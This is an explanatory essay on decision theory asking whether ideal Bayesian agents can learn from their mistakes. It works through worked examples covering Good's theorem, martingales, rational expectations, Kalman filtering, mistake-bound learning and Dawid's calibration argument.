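# Learning from mistakes in ideal rational agents that use all available information

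## The ideal agent and the kinds of mistake

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its central figure is the ideal rational agent, a hypothetical chooser that holds its beliefs in degrees, revises them correctly as evidence comes in, knows every truth of logic and mathematics, and always takes the act with the best prospects given what it believes and wants. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, describes such agents as exemplars of ideals that humans cannot fully reach. According to Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, engineers mostly treat the ideal as a gold standard to approximate, while many economists treat it as a simplified model of real choosers.

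People improve largely by noticing their mistakes. It is less clear that an ideal agent could do the same. If it already draws every correct conclusion from what it knows and picks the best act given those conclusions, it is hard to see what its mistakes would be, or what they would teach it. There is a short argument that such an agent has nothing to learn from mistakes, but the argument depends heavily on what "mistake" means.

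### An umbrella and a barometer

*The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) describes an agent who is leaving today for a mountain tour tomorrow and has to decide whether to pack an umbrella. In the example, the area is sunny, so the agent's credence in rain is 0.2. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. An ideal agent's credences are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, so a credence of 0.2 in rain requires a credence of 0.8 in no rain.

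The agent also has utilities, numbers that measure how much it values each result. Here they measure the difference that the umbrella makes. Carrying it in the rain is worth 3, carrying it in dry weather is worth −1, and leaving it at home counts as 0 in either case. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by the credence that it will come about:

- Carry: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2
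- Leave: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0 = 0

The ideal agent leaves the umbrella at home. This choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. In another umbrella case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, two sets of utilities rank the outcomes identically but lead to opposite choices, because the second set makes getting wet less bad relative to the other outcomes.

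Now suppose that the agent owns a barometer. The agent's credence in rain is 0.95 given that the barometer has fallen and 0.15 given that it has not. For these figures to average out at 0.2, the agent's credence that the barometer has fallen must be 0.0625. In 1,600 days, for example, the barometer falls before 100 days, 95 of which are wet. It does not fall before the other 1,500, 225 of which are wet. That makes 320 wet days, or one in five.

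When the agent sees that the barometer has fallen, it conditionalises. This means that on learning some evidence E and nothing more, it replaces its credence in a hypothesis H with its earlier credence in H given E, which is its earlier credence in both together divided by its earlier credence in E. In the picture of 1,600 days, it strikes out the 1,500 days without a fall and keeps the proportions among the rest. Its credence in rain rises to 95 in 100. The expected utility of carrying the umbrella is now 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8, so the agent packs it. If the barometer had not fallen, the expected utility would have been −0.4, and the agent would have left the umbrella at home.

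The agent has changed its mind without making a mistake, because a credence of 0.2 was the right one to hold before looking. The definition does not fully determine the agent's prior, the credences it has before the evidence in question. The prior must be coherent, but coherence alone does not require a credence of 0.2 in rain rather than 0.3.

### Total evidence and free information

An agent "uses all available information" if its credences reflect everything it has learned and everything that follows from what it has learned. The second condition involves the agent's logical omniscience, which is its certainty of every logical and mathematical truth. The agent may still lack relevant information, such as a barometer reading.

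In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap named the first half of this the requirement of total evidence. In Schurz's wording, one should conditionalise on all the relevant evidence one has. Somebody who has seen the barometer fall and still puts the chance of rain at 20 percent breaks the requirement, even though 20 percent is the correct figure given only the local climate. The requirement is a rule for applying probabilities, in addition to the rules for calculating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* notes that Carnap regarded it as part of the methodology of induction.

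A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why a probability based on more information is the better one to use. In his example, a racehorse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that and much more information. If probabilities are simply logical relations between statements, both figures are correct, and it is unclear why one should bet according to the second. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the puzzle back to C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes, and finds forerunners of the now standard answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

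That standard answer is a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. If an ideal agent can make an observation before it chooses without losing any utility, then observing first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away. The expected utility is higher if some possible result would change the choice for the better. The umbrella example shows how the proof works. Each entry below is the expected utility of an act given a reading, multiplied by the agent's credence in that reading.

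| | Barometer has fallen | Barometer has not fallen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0.175 | −0.375 | −0.2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each reading | 0.175 | 0 | 0.175 |

An agent that chooses without looking must pick one row and accept its sum, so it can get at most 0. An agent that looks can pick the best entry in each column, and gets 0.175. Whatever the numbers, picking the best entry in every column yields at least as much as the best single row. A free and infallible forecast would be worth more, 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

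Strictly, Ayer asked about evidence an agent already has, while the theorem is about evidence it could get. According to Torsell, Good replied that what one already knows is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. If consulting it takes almost no effort, it is worth consulting the whole record.

Not everyone accepts total evidence as an ideal. Suppes, in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, points out that working statisticians often set data aside because the full set is too unwieldy, and that deductive logic has no such requirement. Unwieldiness is a good reason not to ask people to meet the requirement, but it matters little for an agent that can calculate without limit. In deductive logic, a valid conclusion stays valid however many premises are added, whereas a single added premise can move a probability from 0.2 to 0.95, so it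 matters which premises the agent has included.

The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Looking must not itself reduce utility. If reading the barometer lowered utility by 0.3 units, the ideal agent would rightly leave it unread. Looking must also leave the world unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. And the agent must be certain that it will conditionalise on what it sees and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who updates perfectly but then picks the worst available act, so that information is harmful to him. Pruss (2026) notes more generally that the theorem is about perfectly rational choice and is plainly false of imperfectly rational agents.

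There is more dispute over whether Good's theorem holds even for ideal agents. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion clearly false. Wheeler reports the Bayesian lore that every apparent exception hides a cost of learning, and some of them surely do. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* gives a harder case. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance narrows the direction down only to the true one and its two neighbours. The agent can buy a bet that the number is odd, or a bet that it is even, at 60 cents for a payout of a dollar. Without looking, it has a credence of one half in each and buys neither. If it looks when the hand is at 53, it learns only that the number is 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so it buys the bet on even and loses. When the number is even, it buys the bet on odd and loses in the same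 way. The agent can foresee that looking will lead it to buy a losing bet, so it does better not to look.

One objection is that an agent that knew its evidence was "52, 53 or 54" could work out that the hand must be at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that the agent does not learn from a blurry glance exactly which evidence it has received, though they grant that this view of perception is contested. If they are right, an agent can conditionalise faultlessly and still be misled in a way it foresaw. Otherwise, Good's theorem holds in this case. Either way, the theorem guarantees only that looking is better in expectation, so a particular observation can still mislead, as when a barometer falls before a fine day.

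### Four kinds of error

An outcome error is a false prediction or a bad result, whether or not the belief or choice behind it was reasonable. For example, an agent might leave its umbrella at home because the barometer is steady, and then get caught in heavy rain.

A decision error is a choice that was not the best one given the agent's own information and aims. For example, a walker sees that the barometer has fallen, puts the chance of rain at 95 percent, and wants to stay dry, but goes out without an umbrella from habit. That choice has 2.8 units less expected utility than taking the umbrella, even on the 5 percent of such days when it doesn't rain.

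Model error occurs when the truth is not among the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive credence. Ortega describes a learner that predicts coin tosses and considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time or that it does so three quarters of the time. The learner initially gives each a credence of one half. Suppose that the coin is fair and that 100 tosses produce 52 heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "three quarters" by three and each tail divides them by three, so a surplus of four heads leaves the odds at 81 to 1. The learner is now almost 99 percent confident in a false hypothesis, even though its arithmetic was correct at every step.

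A processing error is a slip in calculation, memory or execution. Schwarz's example is 23 × 17. The answer is 391, which has probability 1 on any evidence, so someone who gets 381 did not lack evidence about the world. Pruss (2021) compares credences left over from a past mistake to stolen property, because one should go back and fix them. But the fix is not conditionalisation, which only updates the agent's current credences.

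By definition, then, the ideal agent commits no decision errors and no processing errors. The definition does nothing to prevent outcome errors. Nor does it obviously prevent model errors, since a coherent prior can leave the truth out. (Poor calibration, a mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, shows up only over many forecasts and can have more than one of these causes.)

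An agent that decides perfectly can still make outcome errors, because even the best policy determines only the probability of each result. Over the 1,600 days, the agent that reads its barometer and acts on it gets caught in the rain 225 times and carries its umbrella under a clear sky 5 times. It therefore has a bad result on 230 days, about one in seven, without making a bad decision. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) state formally in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that even when an agent follows the optimal policy, the utility it actually receives is in general a random variable.

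A bad result can still be evidence of a bad decision to someone who does not know how the decision was made. Suppose a neighbour thinks it equally likely that a walker reads the barometer every day and that the walker owns one but never looks at it. A walker who reads it comes home wet on 225 days in 1,600. One who never looks, and so never packs the umbrella, comes home wet on 320. Seeing the walker come home wet once should therefore raise the neighbour's credence that the walker never looks from 50 to about 59 percent. An agent that is certain of how it chose learns nothing about its choice from getting wet.

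### The argument in premises

The case against learning from mistakes can now be set out:

1. A mistake that an agent can learn from is something that the agent had reason to avoid.
2. An agent that uses all its information correctly always avoids what it has reason to avoid.
3. The ideal agent uses all its information correctly.
4. So the ideal agent never makes a mistake that it had reason to avoid. (From 2 and 3.)
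5. So the ideal agent makes no mistake that it can learn from. (From 1 and 4.)

If the words keep the same meanings throughout, the first three lines entail the last two. Premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 2 also seems true, at least if "reason" means a reason that the agent's own information supplies. The expected utilities would reflect any such reason against an act, and the agent would choose something else. Good's theorem strengthens the premise where its conditions hold, because the agent will also have gathered any reasons it could get without losing utility.

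Premise 1 is also somewhat plausible. If nothing the agent knew counted against leaving the umbrella at home, then anyone in exactly that position should do the same, and it is hard to see what lesson there is to learn. One might reply that the agent will never be in exactly that position again, since it now knows about one more wet day.

"Mistake" may not mean the same thing throughout the argument. If it means a decision error, the argument works, but the conclusion does little more than repeat the definition of the agent. If it means an outcome error, the conclusion is surprising, but premise 1 assumes what is in dispute, because the soaked agent had no reason to pack the umbrella and may still have learned something from the soaking. "Reason" can also change meaning. In one sense, tomorrow's rain is a reason to pack the umbrella today, whether or not anyone could know about it, and in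 that sense premise 2 is false on 230 days in 1,600.

The coin learner is an even more awkward case. Nothing in its information suggested considering a fair coin, so by the standard of premise 2 it had no reason to avoid its error. It is still badly wrong, and whether it could ever learn this from more tosses is a separate question from whether it was at fault.

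## What a failed prediction teaches an ideal agent

The mathematical case against learning from false predictions is that an ideal agent's forecast errors have no pattern the agent could have corrected for in advance. If learning from mistakes means finding and removing such a pattern, the agent has nothing to learn. But it still changes its forecasts after almost every error. In one well-known setting, it does so by a rule that economists had proposed to describe how ordinary people forecast.

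### Errors without a pattern

Let X be a quantity the agent wants to predict, and let I be all the information it has. The agent forecasts the expected value m = E[X | I], which is the average of the possible values of X weighted by the agent's credences. Its error is e = X − m.

1. Given I, the expected error is E[X | I] − m = 0.
2. Let Z be anything the agent can work out from I, such as yesterday's rainfall or its own last error. Given I, Z is a fixed number, so E[eZ | I] = Z × E[e | I] = 0.
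3. Averaging over everything that I might have been gives E[eZ] = 0. Since e also has an average of zero, e and Z are uncorrelated.

The agent's past errors are part of its information, I, so its next error is uncorrelated with them too. If the agent thought that its forecasts were too low after a dry week, it would already have raised them.

The barometer from the umbrella example shows which errors this rules out. Let X be 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one, and let the error be X minus the forecast. On the 100 days after the barometer falls, the agent forecasts 0.95, so its error is +0.05 on 95 days and −0.95 on 5, and these add up to zero. On the other 1,500 days it forecasts 0.15, and the errors again add up to zero. A forecaster who ignores the barometer and says 0.2 every day also has errors that add up to zero over all 1,600 days, but they average +0.75 on the 100 days after the barometer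 falls. This forecaster can learn from that mistake by using the barometer.

Uncorrelated errors can still be partly predictable. After a fall, the agent knows that its error will probably be small and positive, but it can't use this to improve the forecast because the rare negative error is 19 times as large.

The derivation also calculates every expectation from the agent's own credences. If those credences differ from the actual frequencies, the errors can have a pattern that the agent does not expect, as happens to the coin learner that never considered a fair coin. Step 2 assumes that the agent knows what its information is. The agent in Ahmed and Salow's unmarked clock case doesn't know this, so its errors follow a pattern.

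### The expected change of mind is zero

A similar result holds for credences. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that merely contemplating possible future data gives an agent no new information, and so should not change its credences. It follows that the agent's expected future credence equals its present one. To prove this, we multiply the credence in H given each possible observation by the credence in that observation, and the products add up to the present credence in H. This is why the barometer figures had to average 0.2.

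Metodiev and colleagues give an example in which an analyst is undecided between two hypotheses about a series of trials. Under the first, the chance of success is exactly one half. Under the second, it could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. After five successes in a row, the analyst's credence in the second hypothesis has risen from 0.5 to about 0.84. A sixth success, which has a probability of 0.80, would raise it to 0.90, and a failure would lower it to 0.60. The analyst is therefore fairly sure that the next trial will strengthen this belief, but should not strengthen it now. The possible fall is four times as large as the possible rise and one quarter as likely, so the expected change is zero. Metodiev and colleagues add that this holds however far ahead the analyst looks, even over the next 100 billion observations. Statisticians call a sequence with this property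 a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.

Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that a rational forecaster's credences should often drift steadily in one direction, although people sometimes conclude otherwise. Suppose an agent gives a 10 percent chance to some event happening within ten days, with 1 percent for each day. If the first day passes quietly, its credence falls to 9/99, or about 9.1 percent, and will probably keep falling on the following days. A small chance of a jump to 100 percent exactly balances these small, likely falls.

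The theory also limits how much credences should move. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) shows that a Bayesian's expected belief movement equals their expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement here is the squared change in credence, and the uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p). Before the agent looks at the barometer, its uncertainty about rain is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Afterwards it averages 0.1225. The difference, 0.0375, equals the average squared change in credence. An agent whose credences move a lot but who becomes no more certain is therefore probably doing something wrong. People seem to do this. Brown and Chan's *How Much Can I Make* (2025) applies the test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and finds that average belief movement was 5.18 times the average uncertainty reduction, where a Bayesian's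 would equal it. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, states the equality between present and expected future credence for someone who is certain of remaining rational. Without that certainty, the equality can fail. In an example from Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, you are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, and equally sure that after ten drinks you would think you could. You should not raise your present credence that you could drive safely to match. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes the general idea as treating your future self as an expert, which you should not do when you expect that self to be drunk.

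Philosophers disagree about whether a sober, rational person can predict the direction in which their beliefs will change. Kevin Dorst argues that they can, and uses this to explain political polarization, while *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view that they cannot. Either way, an agent cannot expect its credence to rise on average if it is certain that it will conditionalise and will know exactly what it has learned. If it thought that tomorrow's evidence would on average show today's credence to be too low, it would raise that credence today.

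### Rational expectations

Economists have their own version of the idea that good forecasters make no systematic errors. *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) proposes that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Muth considered a crop that cannot be stored and must be planted a season before it is sold. Farmers plant more if they expect a high price, and the price then depends on how much they planted and on the weather.

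If we measure prices as deviations from their normal level and assume that buyers respond to price twice as strongly as farmers do, the model predicts a price equal to minus one half of the price farmers expect. An older theory, the cobweb theorem, assumed that farmers expect last year's price to repeat. If last year's price was 10 above normal, they plant heavily and the new price averages 5 below. If it is 5 below, they expect that price again, plant too little, and the next price averages 2.5 above. Each year the price tends to land on the opposite side of normal from where farmers expected it. According to Muth, the economist Henry Schultz noticed that such farmers do not learn from experience, but did not consider this extremely improbable.

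Muth objected that anyone who understood the market could profit from the farmers' errors, for example by running a farm or selling forecasts. This opportunity disappears only when the farmers' average expectation equals the model's prediction. Here the model predicts a price of minus one half the expected price, so the two are equal only at zero, the normal price. If each year's weather is independent of the last, farmers who expect the normal price will still be wrong almost every year, but they should not change their forecast in response.

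Sargent's *Rational Expectations* sums up the concept as the claim that outcomes do not differ systematically from what people expected. This allows for errors, but it requires more than being an ideal agent does. An ideal agent's errors have no pattern according to its own credences, whereas the errors of Muth's farmers have no pattern in fact, because the farmers' expectations agree on average with how the market actually works. An ideal agent with an unlucky prior could expect the wrong price for several seasons.

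DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, complained that the economic literature was strangely vague about how people would arrive at rational expectations. Sargent's informal answer is that people who must repeatedly forecast the same price adjust their forecasting rules to remove avoidable errors. If so, forecasters who have nothing systematic left to learn from their errors reached that point by learning from earlier ones.

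Errors can show a pattern even when there is nothing to correct. Surveys had found that businesses generally underestimated actual changes. Muth showed that unbiased forecasts should do the same, because forecasts vary less than outcomes do. In the barometer example, the agent's forecast of rain averages 39 percent before wet days and 15 percent before dry ones. Someone who looked only at the wet days would think the agent badly underestimates rain, but no one can sort the days this way until they have happened.

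### What a single failure changes

An error can still change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent watches a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. Its prior for that chance is uniform, so it treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the agent's credence that the next trial will succeed is (s + 1)/(n + 2), a formula due to Laplace. After 8 successes in 8 trials, this credence is 9/10.

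| Result of the ninth trial | Credence beforehand | New forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 10/11 ≈ 0.909 | +1/110 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 9/11 ≈ 0.818 | −9/110 |

The average change in the forecast is 0.9 × 1/110 − 0.1 × 9/110 = 0, as it has to be. But the forecast changes either way, and a failure changes it nine times as much as a success does.

One can also write the update in terms of the error. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, then

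new forecast = old forecast + 1/11 × (result − old forecast).

A failure gives an error of −0.9, so the forecast drops by 0.9/11, or about 0.082. After n trials, the weight on the next error is 1/(n + 3), which falls from 1/3 for the first trial to about one in a thousand after 998 trials. The agent also makes an error of 0.1 when the trial succeeds, because it forecast 0.9 and the result was 1.

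An agent can learn from an error that is uncorrelated with everything it knows, because the error is correlated with the chance of success, which the agent does not know. The higher that chance is, the more often the error will be positive. *Signal Extraction in the Case of a Random Walk Observed with Error* gives the general formula, in which the new estimate equals the old one plus a weight times the gap between what the agent observed and what it expected. The weight is the covariance between the unknown quantity and the observation, divided by the variance of the observation. After the 8 successes, the covariance is 9/1100 and the variance is 99/1100, so the weight is 1/11.

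If the agent had been certain that the chance was 0.9, the covariance would have been zero. The failure would have been just as surprising, but the agent would have learned nothing from it about later trials. A failed prediction is informative only if the agent was unsure about something relevant to the result.

The walker who left the umbrella at home because the barometer was steady, and got soaked, can learn from the soaking. Suppose the walker's credence in rain of 0.15 came from a uniform prior and 18 earlier days with a steady barometer, 2 of them wet, since (2 + 1)/(18 + 2) = 0.15. The soaking raises it to 4/21, or 0.19. With the utilities given earlier, carrying the umbrella is worthwhile only when the credence exceeds 0.25, so the walker should still leave it at home the next time the barometer is steady. A second soaking raises the credence to 5/22, or 0.23, and a third raises it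 to 6/23, or 0.26, so the walker starts carrying the umbrella even when the barometer is steady. All three choices that led to a soaking were correct, and the walker had no reason to choose differently, yet their outcomes changed the walker's behaviour. So premise 1 of the argument, that one can learn only from mistakes one had reason to avoid, is false of outcome errors.

A defender of the argument could reply that the walker learned from an observation that just happened to be a mistake too. This reply has some merit. Before the ninth trial, the agent's credence that the tenth would succeed, given a failure on the ninth, was already 9/11. The failure exposed no flaw in the agent's thinking and only determined which of its conditional credences now applied, as a success would also have done. Someone who thinks that learning from a mistake requires discovering a flaw in one's earlier thinking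 can therefore still deny that the ideal agent does it. But that claim is much narrower than the claim that the agent has nothing to learn from being wrong.

### Correcting a fixed share of the error

When an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening, an ideal agent learns less and less from each error as trials accumulate. This does not hold if the chance keeps changing.

Imagine an agent that follows the level of a lake with a crude gauge. Each night the level drifts up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and each morning's reading is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The agent knows both figures, and all the distributions are normal, or bell-shaped. The agent then updates by a procedure called the Kalman filter:

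- The agent starts with an estimate of 100 cm and a variance (squared standard deviation) of 100, so it is very unsure.
- The gauge reads 120, an error of 20. The gauge's variance is 25, so the weight on the error, called the Kalman gain, is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8.
- The new estimate is 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 116, and the variance falls to 100 × (1 − 0.8) = 20.
- Overnight the drift adds 1 to the variance, making it 21. The next gain is 21/(21 + 25) = 0.46.
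- The second reading is 111, an error of −5, so the estimate falls by 2.3 to about 113.7.

Baley and Veldkamp (2022), in *Bayesian Learning*, describe the same kind of step in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. The precision after a signal is the precision before it plus the signal's precision. For the first reading, this is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, which again gives a variance of 20.

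As the readings continue, the gain falls, but not to zero, because each reading removes some uncertainty and the lake's drift each night adds some back. The two balance when the variance just before a reading is 5.52 and the gain is 0.181. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, a lecture in an online economics course, calculates these figures for the same two standard deviations. From then on, the agent corrects its estimate by 18 percent of each error for as long as the lake keeps drifting. If the drift stopped, the gain would continue to shrink, as it did for the trials.

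Economists already knew this rule. In 1956 Milton Friedman suggested that consumers forecast their income by averaging their past incomes, with weights that shrink by a constant proportion for each step back in time. This is equivalent to revising the last forecast by a fixed share of its error, and economists call it adaptive expectations. Friedman's justification was informal. As QuantEcon explains, Muth published a paper in 1960 that worked backwards from the rule and found that it gives the best forecasts when the observed quantity is a random walk plus noise. The lake follows a random walk, since each night's drift is independent of the last. With the lake's figures, the latest reading gets a weight of 0.181, the one before it 0.148, the one before that 0.121, and so on.

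A forecaster who expects each reading to repeat the last one corrects 100 percent of every error, which is too much. On this lake, that forecaster's successive errors have a correlation of −0.49, because most of each apparent change was noise that disappears the next day. The average squared error is 51, compared with 30.5 for the ideal agent. If a forecaster corrects nothing, the lake drifts away from the forecast and the errors stay on one side for long stretches. The ideal agent's errors are uncorrelated because it corrects the right share of each one, 0.181.

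The right share of the last error to correct depends on the environment. If the drift and the gauge error had equal standard deviations, it would be 62 percent. In Muth's crop market, if each shock to supply is permanent, the rational farmer corrects two thirds of the last error, because the farmers' own response to a higher price offsets the remaining third. If the shocks last only one season, the right share is zero. Adaptive expectations are best only for an agent that has only past readings. If the agent hears that someone upstream is about to open a dam, it should use that too.

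The gain depends only on the variances, so large errors do not increase it, and the agent could have calculated every future gain before taking any readings. If the gauge is off by 20 cm every morning for a month, the agent will keep giving it the same weight, unless its hypotheses included a faulty gauge from the start.

### Learning only from mistakes

The agents discussed so far used hypotheses that give only probabilities, so a failed prediction never fully refutes a hypothesis. If each hypothesis instead gives a definite answer to every question, a mistake can eliminate hypotheses, and one can prove a limit on the number of mistakes.

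Suppose there are 1,024 such hypotheses and one of them is true. A learner faces a series of yes-or-no questions, predicts each answer, and then hears the right one. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) analyses the halving algorithm, in which the learner keeps a list of all the hypotheses that fit the answers so far and predicts the answer that most of them imply. If the prediction is wrong, the learner removes at least half of the list. One mistake leaves at most 512 hypotheses, two leave at most 256, and ten leave at most 1. The learner never removes the true hypothesis, so after ten mistakes it is the only one left and the learner makes no more mistakes. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

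This guarantee is strong because it holds for any questions in any order, even if an adversary picks them. But we can't use it to predict when the mistakes will happen, because the adversary could repeat one easy question a thousand times first.

Ten is a maximum, and the actual number of mistakes depends on the hypotheses. If a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes and each question asks about a single box, a learner who keeps predicting "no" errs at most once. But when the hypotheses are about a secret number from 1 to 1,024, and each question asks whether it is above some value, an adversary can force any learner to make ten mistakes. Littlestone also constructs a set of nine hypotheses for which the halving algorithm can make three mistakes, while a better algorithm never makes more than two. For each possible answer, the better algorithm calculates how many further mistakes an adversary could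 force if that answer were right. It then predicts the answer with the larger number, instead of the answer that most hypotheses support.

An ideal agent that has equal credence in all the hypotheses and aims only to predict correctly would still use majority voting. It learns the right answer whatever it predicts, so predicting the more probable answer is always best, as long as its predictions do not influence the questions. The cleverer algorithm makes fewer mistakes in the worst case, but the ideal agent minimizes the expected number of mistakes. If its credences are unequal, the agent predicts the answer with more total credence behind it. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining credence, so if the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/8, the agent can make at most three mistakes. If the truth has a prior of zero, this argument puts no limit on the number of mistakes, which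 is the problem of model error.

Littlestone observes that the bound of ten still holds if the learner revises its list only after a mistake and ignores every correct prediction. The same proof works because it counts only what mistakes remove. Any learner with a guaranteed maximum number of mistakes can be made "conservative" in this sense, with the same maximum, by showing the original learner only the questions it gets wrong. The original learner then errs on every question it is shown, so the number of these questions can't exceed the maximum.

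In this setting, a conservative learner, which learns only from its mistakes, has as good a guarantee as before. An ideal agent also conditionalises on the answer when its prediction is correct. If each question about the secret number splits the remaining candidates in half, the answer eliminates half of them whether the agent's prediction is right or wrong. After ten questions the agent knows the number, and on average it has made only five mistakes. The conservative learner eliminates nothing when it is right, so it can take far longer to identify the number.

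When outcomes depend on chance, a learner that ignores its correct predictions can keep making avoidable errors indefinitely. Suppose the unknown chance of success in the earlier trials is 90 percent. A learner with a uniform prior predicts success whenever its credence in success is at least one half, and updates only after a wrong prediction. Its credence stays at one half until the first failure, which lowers it to one third. It then predicts failure until the next success returns its credence to one half, and the cycle repeats. Its credence never rises above one half, and in the long run it errs on 18 percent of the trials. The ideal agent also updates on its correct predictions, so it soon settles on predicting success every time and errs on 10 percent.

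## Why a coherent forecaster cannot correct its own calibration

Dawid argued in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that an ideal agent cannot use its own record to correct its forecasts. Suppose it rained on only 20 percent of the days for which a forecaster had given a 30 percent chance of rain. This looks like a mistake that the forecaster could correct by saying 20 percent whenever it is inclined to say 30. But an ideal agent is certain in advance that its forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run, and it would become incoherent if it made this correction because of its record.

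### Forecasts with feedback

Each day, Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing how all its earlier forecasts turned out. It has a single prior over everything it might ever observe, and each forecast is its credence in rain given everything it has observed so far.

The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast, and so on. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful, since the forecaster who ignored the barometer and said 20 percent every day was perfectly calibrated.

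To test a forecaster, we can choose a set of days and compare the average forecast for those days with the proportion that were wet. The set could contain every day, only Sundays, or only days with a forecast near 30 percent. The one restriction is that we must decide in advance whether to include each day, using only what the forecaster knows by then. Otherwise we could pick the dry days afterwards, and almost every forecaster would fail.

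Dawid proved that, for any such infinite set, the forecaster has credence 1 that the gap between the average forecast and the proportion of wet days will shrink to zero.

The proof uses the earlier result that an ideal agent's errors have an expected value of zero and are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The error of a rain forecast has a variance of at most 1/4. The average of n errors has a variance of at most 1/(4n), so its standard deviation is at most 5 percentage points for 100 days and half a point for 10,000.

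This makes a large gap unlikely on any one distant date, but Dawid needs the gap to shrink and stay small. He divides the first error in the set by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3, and so on, and keeps a running total:

1. The expected change in the total is always zero, so the total is a martingale.
2. Its variance never exceeds 1/4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...), which is π²/24, or about 0.41.
3. A martingale whose variance stays below a fixed limit settles down to some finite value with probability 1.
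4. If this total settles down, the plain average of the errors must tend to zero. (This step is a standard result called Kronecker's lemma.)

As with that earlier result, all the probabilities are the forecaster's own, so its forecasts may in fact be badly calibrated.

The certainty also applies only to the infinite long run. An agent that makes 100 forecasts of 50 percent should have a credence of about 6 percent that the observed frequency will differ from 50 percent by 10 points or more. For 1,000 such forecasts, that credence should be below one in a billion.

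### Eighty out of a hundred

Dawid also considers a forecaster that predicts the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. Each day it states a median, a temperature that it thinks the true maximum is equally likely to fall above or below. After many days it finds that 80 percent of the maximums were above its medians.

Each day, by the definition of a median, the forecaster's credence that the next day's maximum will be above its median forecast is one half, whatever happened on earlier days. To the forecaster, the results are therefore like independent tosses of a fair coin. Its credence that at least 80 of the first 100 maximums will be above their medians is the probability of at least 80 heads in 100 tosses, which is about one in 1.8 billion.

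Every coherent forecaster must have this credence. A forecaster with a more flexible prior will move its medians faster when the weather turns warm, but it can't have a higher credence in being wrong in this way.

An outsider can reasonably have a much higher credence that the next maximum will exceed the forecaster's median. Suppose it is spring, and the forecaster's prior treats every day as a draw from the same fixed range of temperatures. As the days get warmer, its medians lag behind, and anyone who knows about the seasons can predict that most maximums will be above them. The forecaster has to treat the 80 maximums out of 100 that exceeded its medians as an extraordinary coincidence, and its own credence that the next one will do so is still one half.

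This result depends on feedback. Dawid discusses earlier work by J. M. Harrison about someone who estimates unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the Soviet Union. If they hear the answers only at the end, they can coherently suspect that all their estimates are too low, because one person made them all. If they hear each answer before making the next estimate, a coherent person who suspects they estimate too low will already have raised the next estimate to allow for it.

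### Why recalibration is incoherent

Several statisticians suggested that a poorly calibrated forecaster should adjust its probabilities. For example, if it has rained on only 20 percent of the days when the forecaster gave a 30 percent chance of rain, they would have the forecaster lower its next 30 percent forecast to 20 percent.

Dawid objects that the forecaster would then be giving the same event two different probabilities, 30 percent before it looks at its record and 20 percent after. Different information can't explain the change, because the record consists only of past forecasts and past weather, and a sequential forecaster had already taken both into account when it arrived at 30 percent.

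An agent that recalibrates can lose money through a pair of bets. Suppose that, before the record comes in, its credence in rain the next day, conditional on one possible record, is 0.30. It should then be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains that day, with a refund if the record turns out differently. If exactly this record occurs and the agent recalibrates to 0.20, it should be willing to sell the ticket for 20 cents, which loses it 10 cents whether or not it rains.

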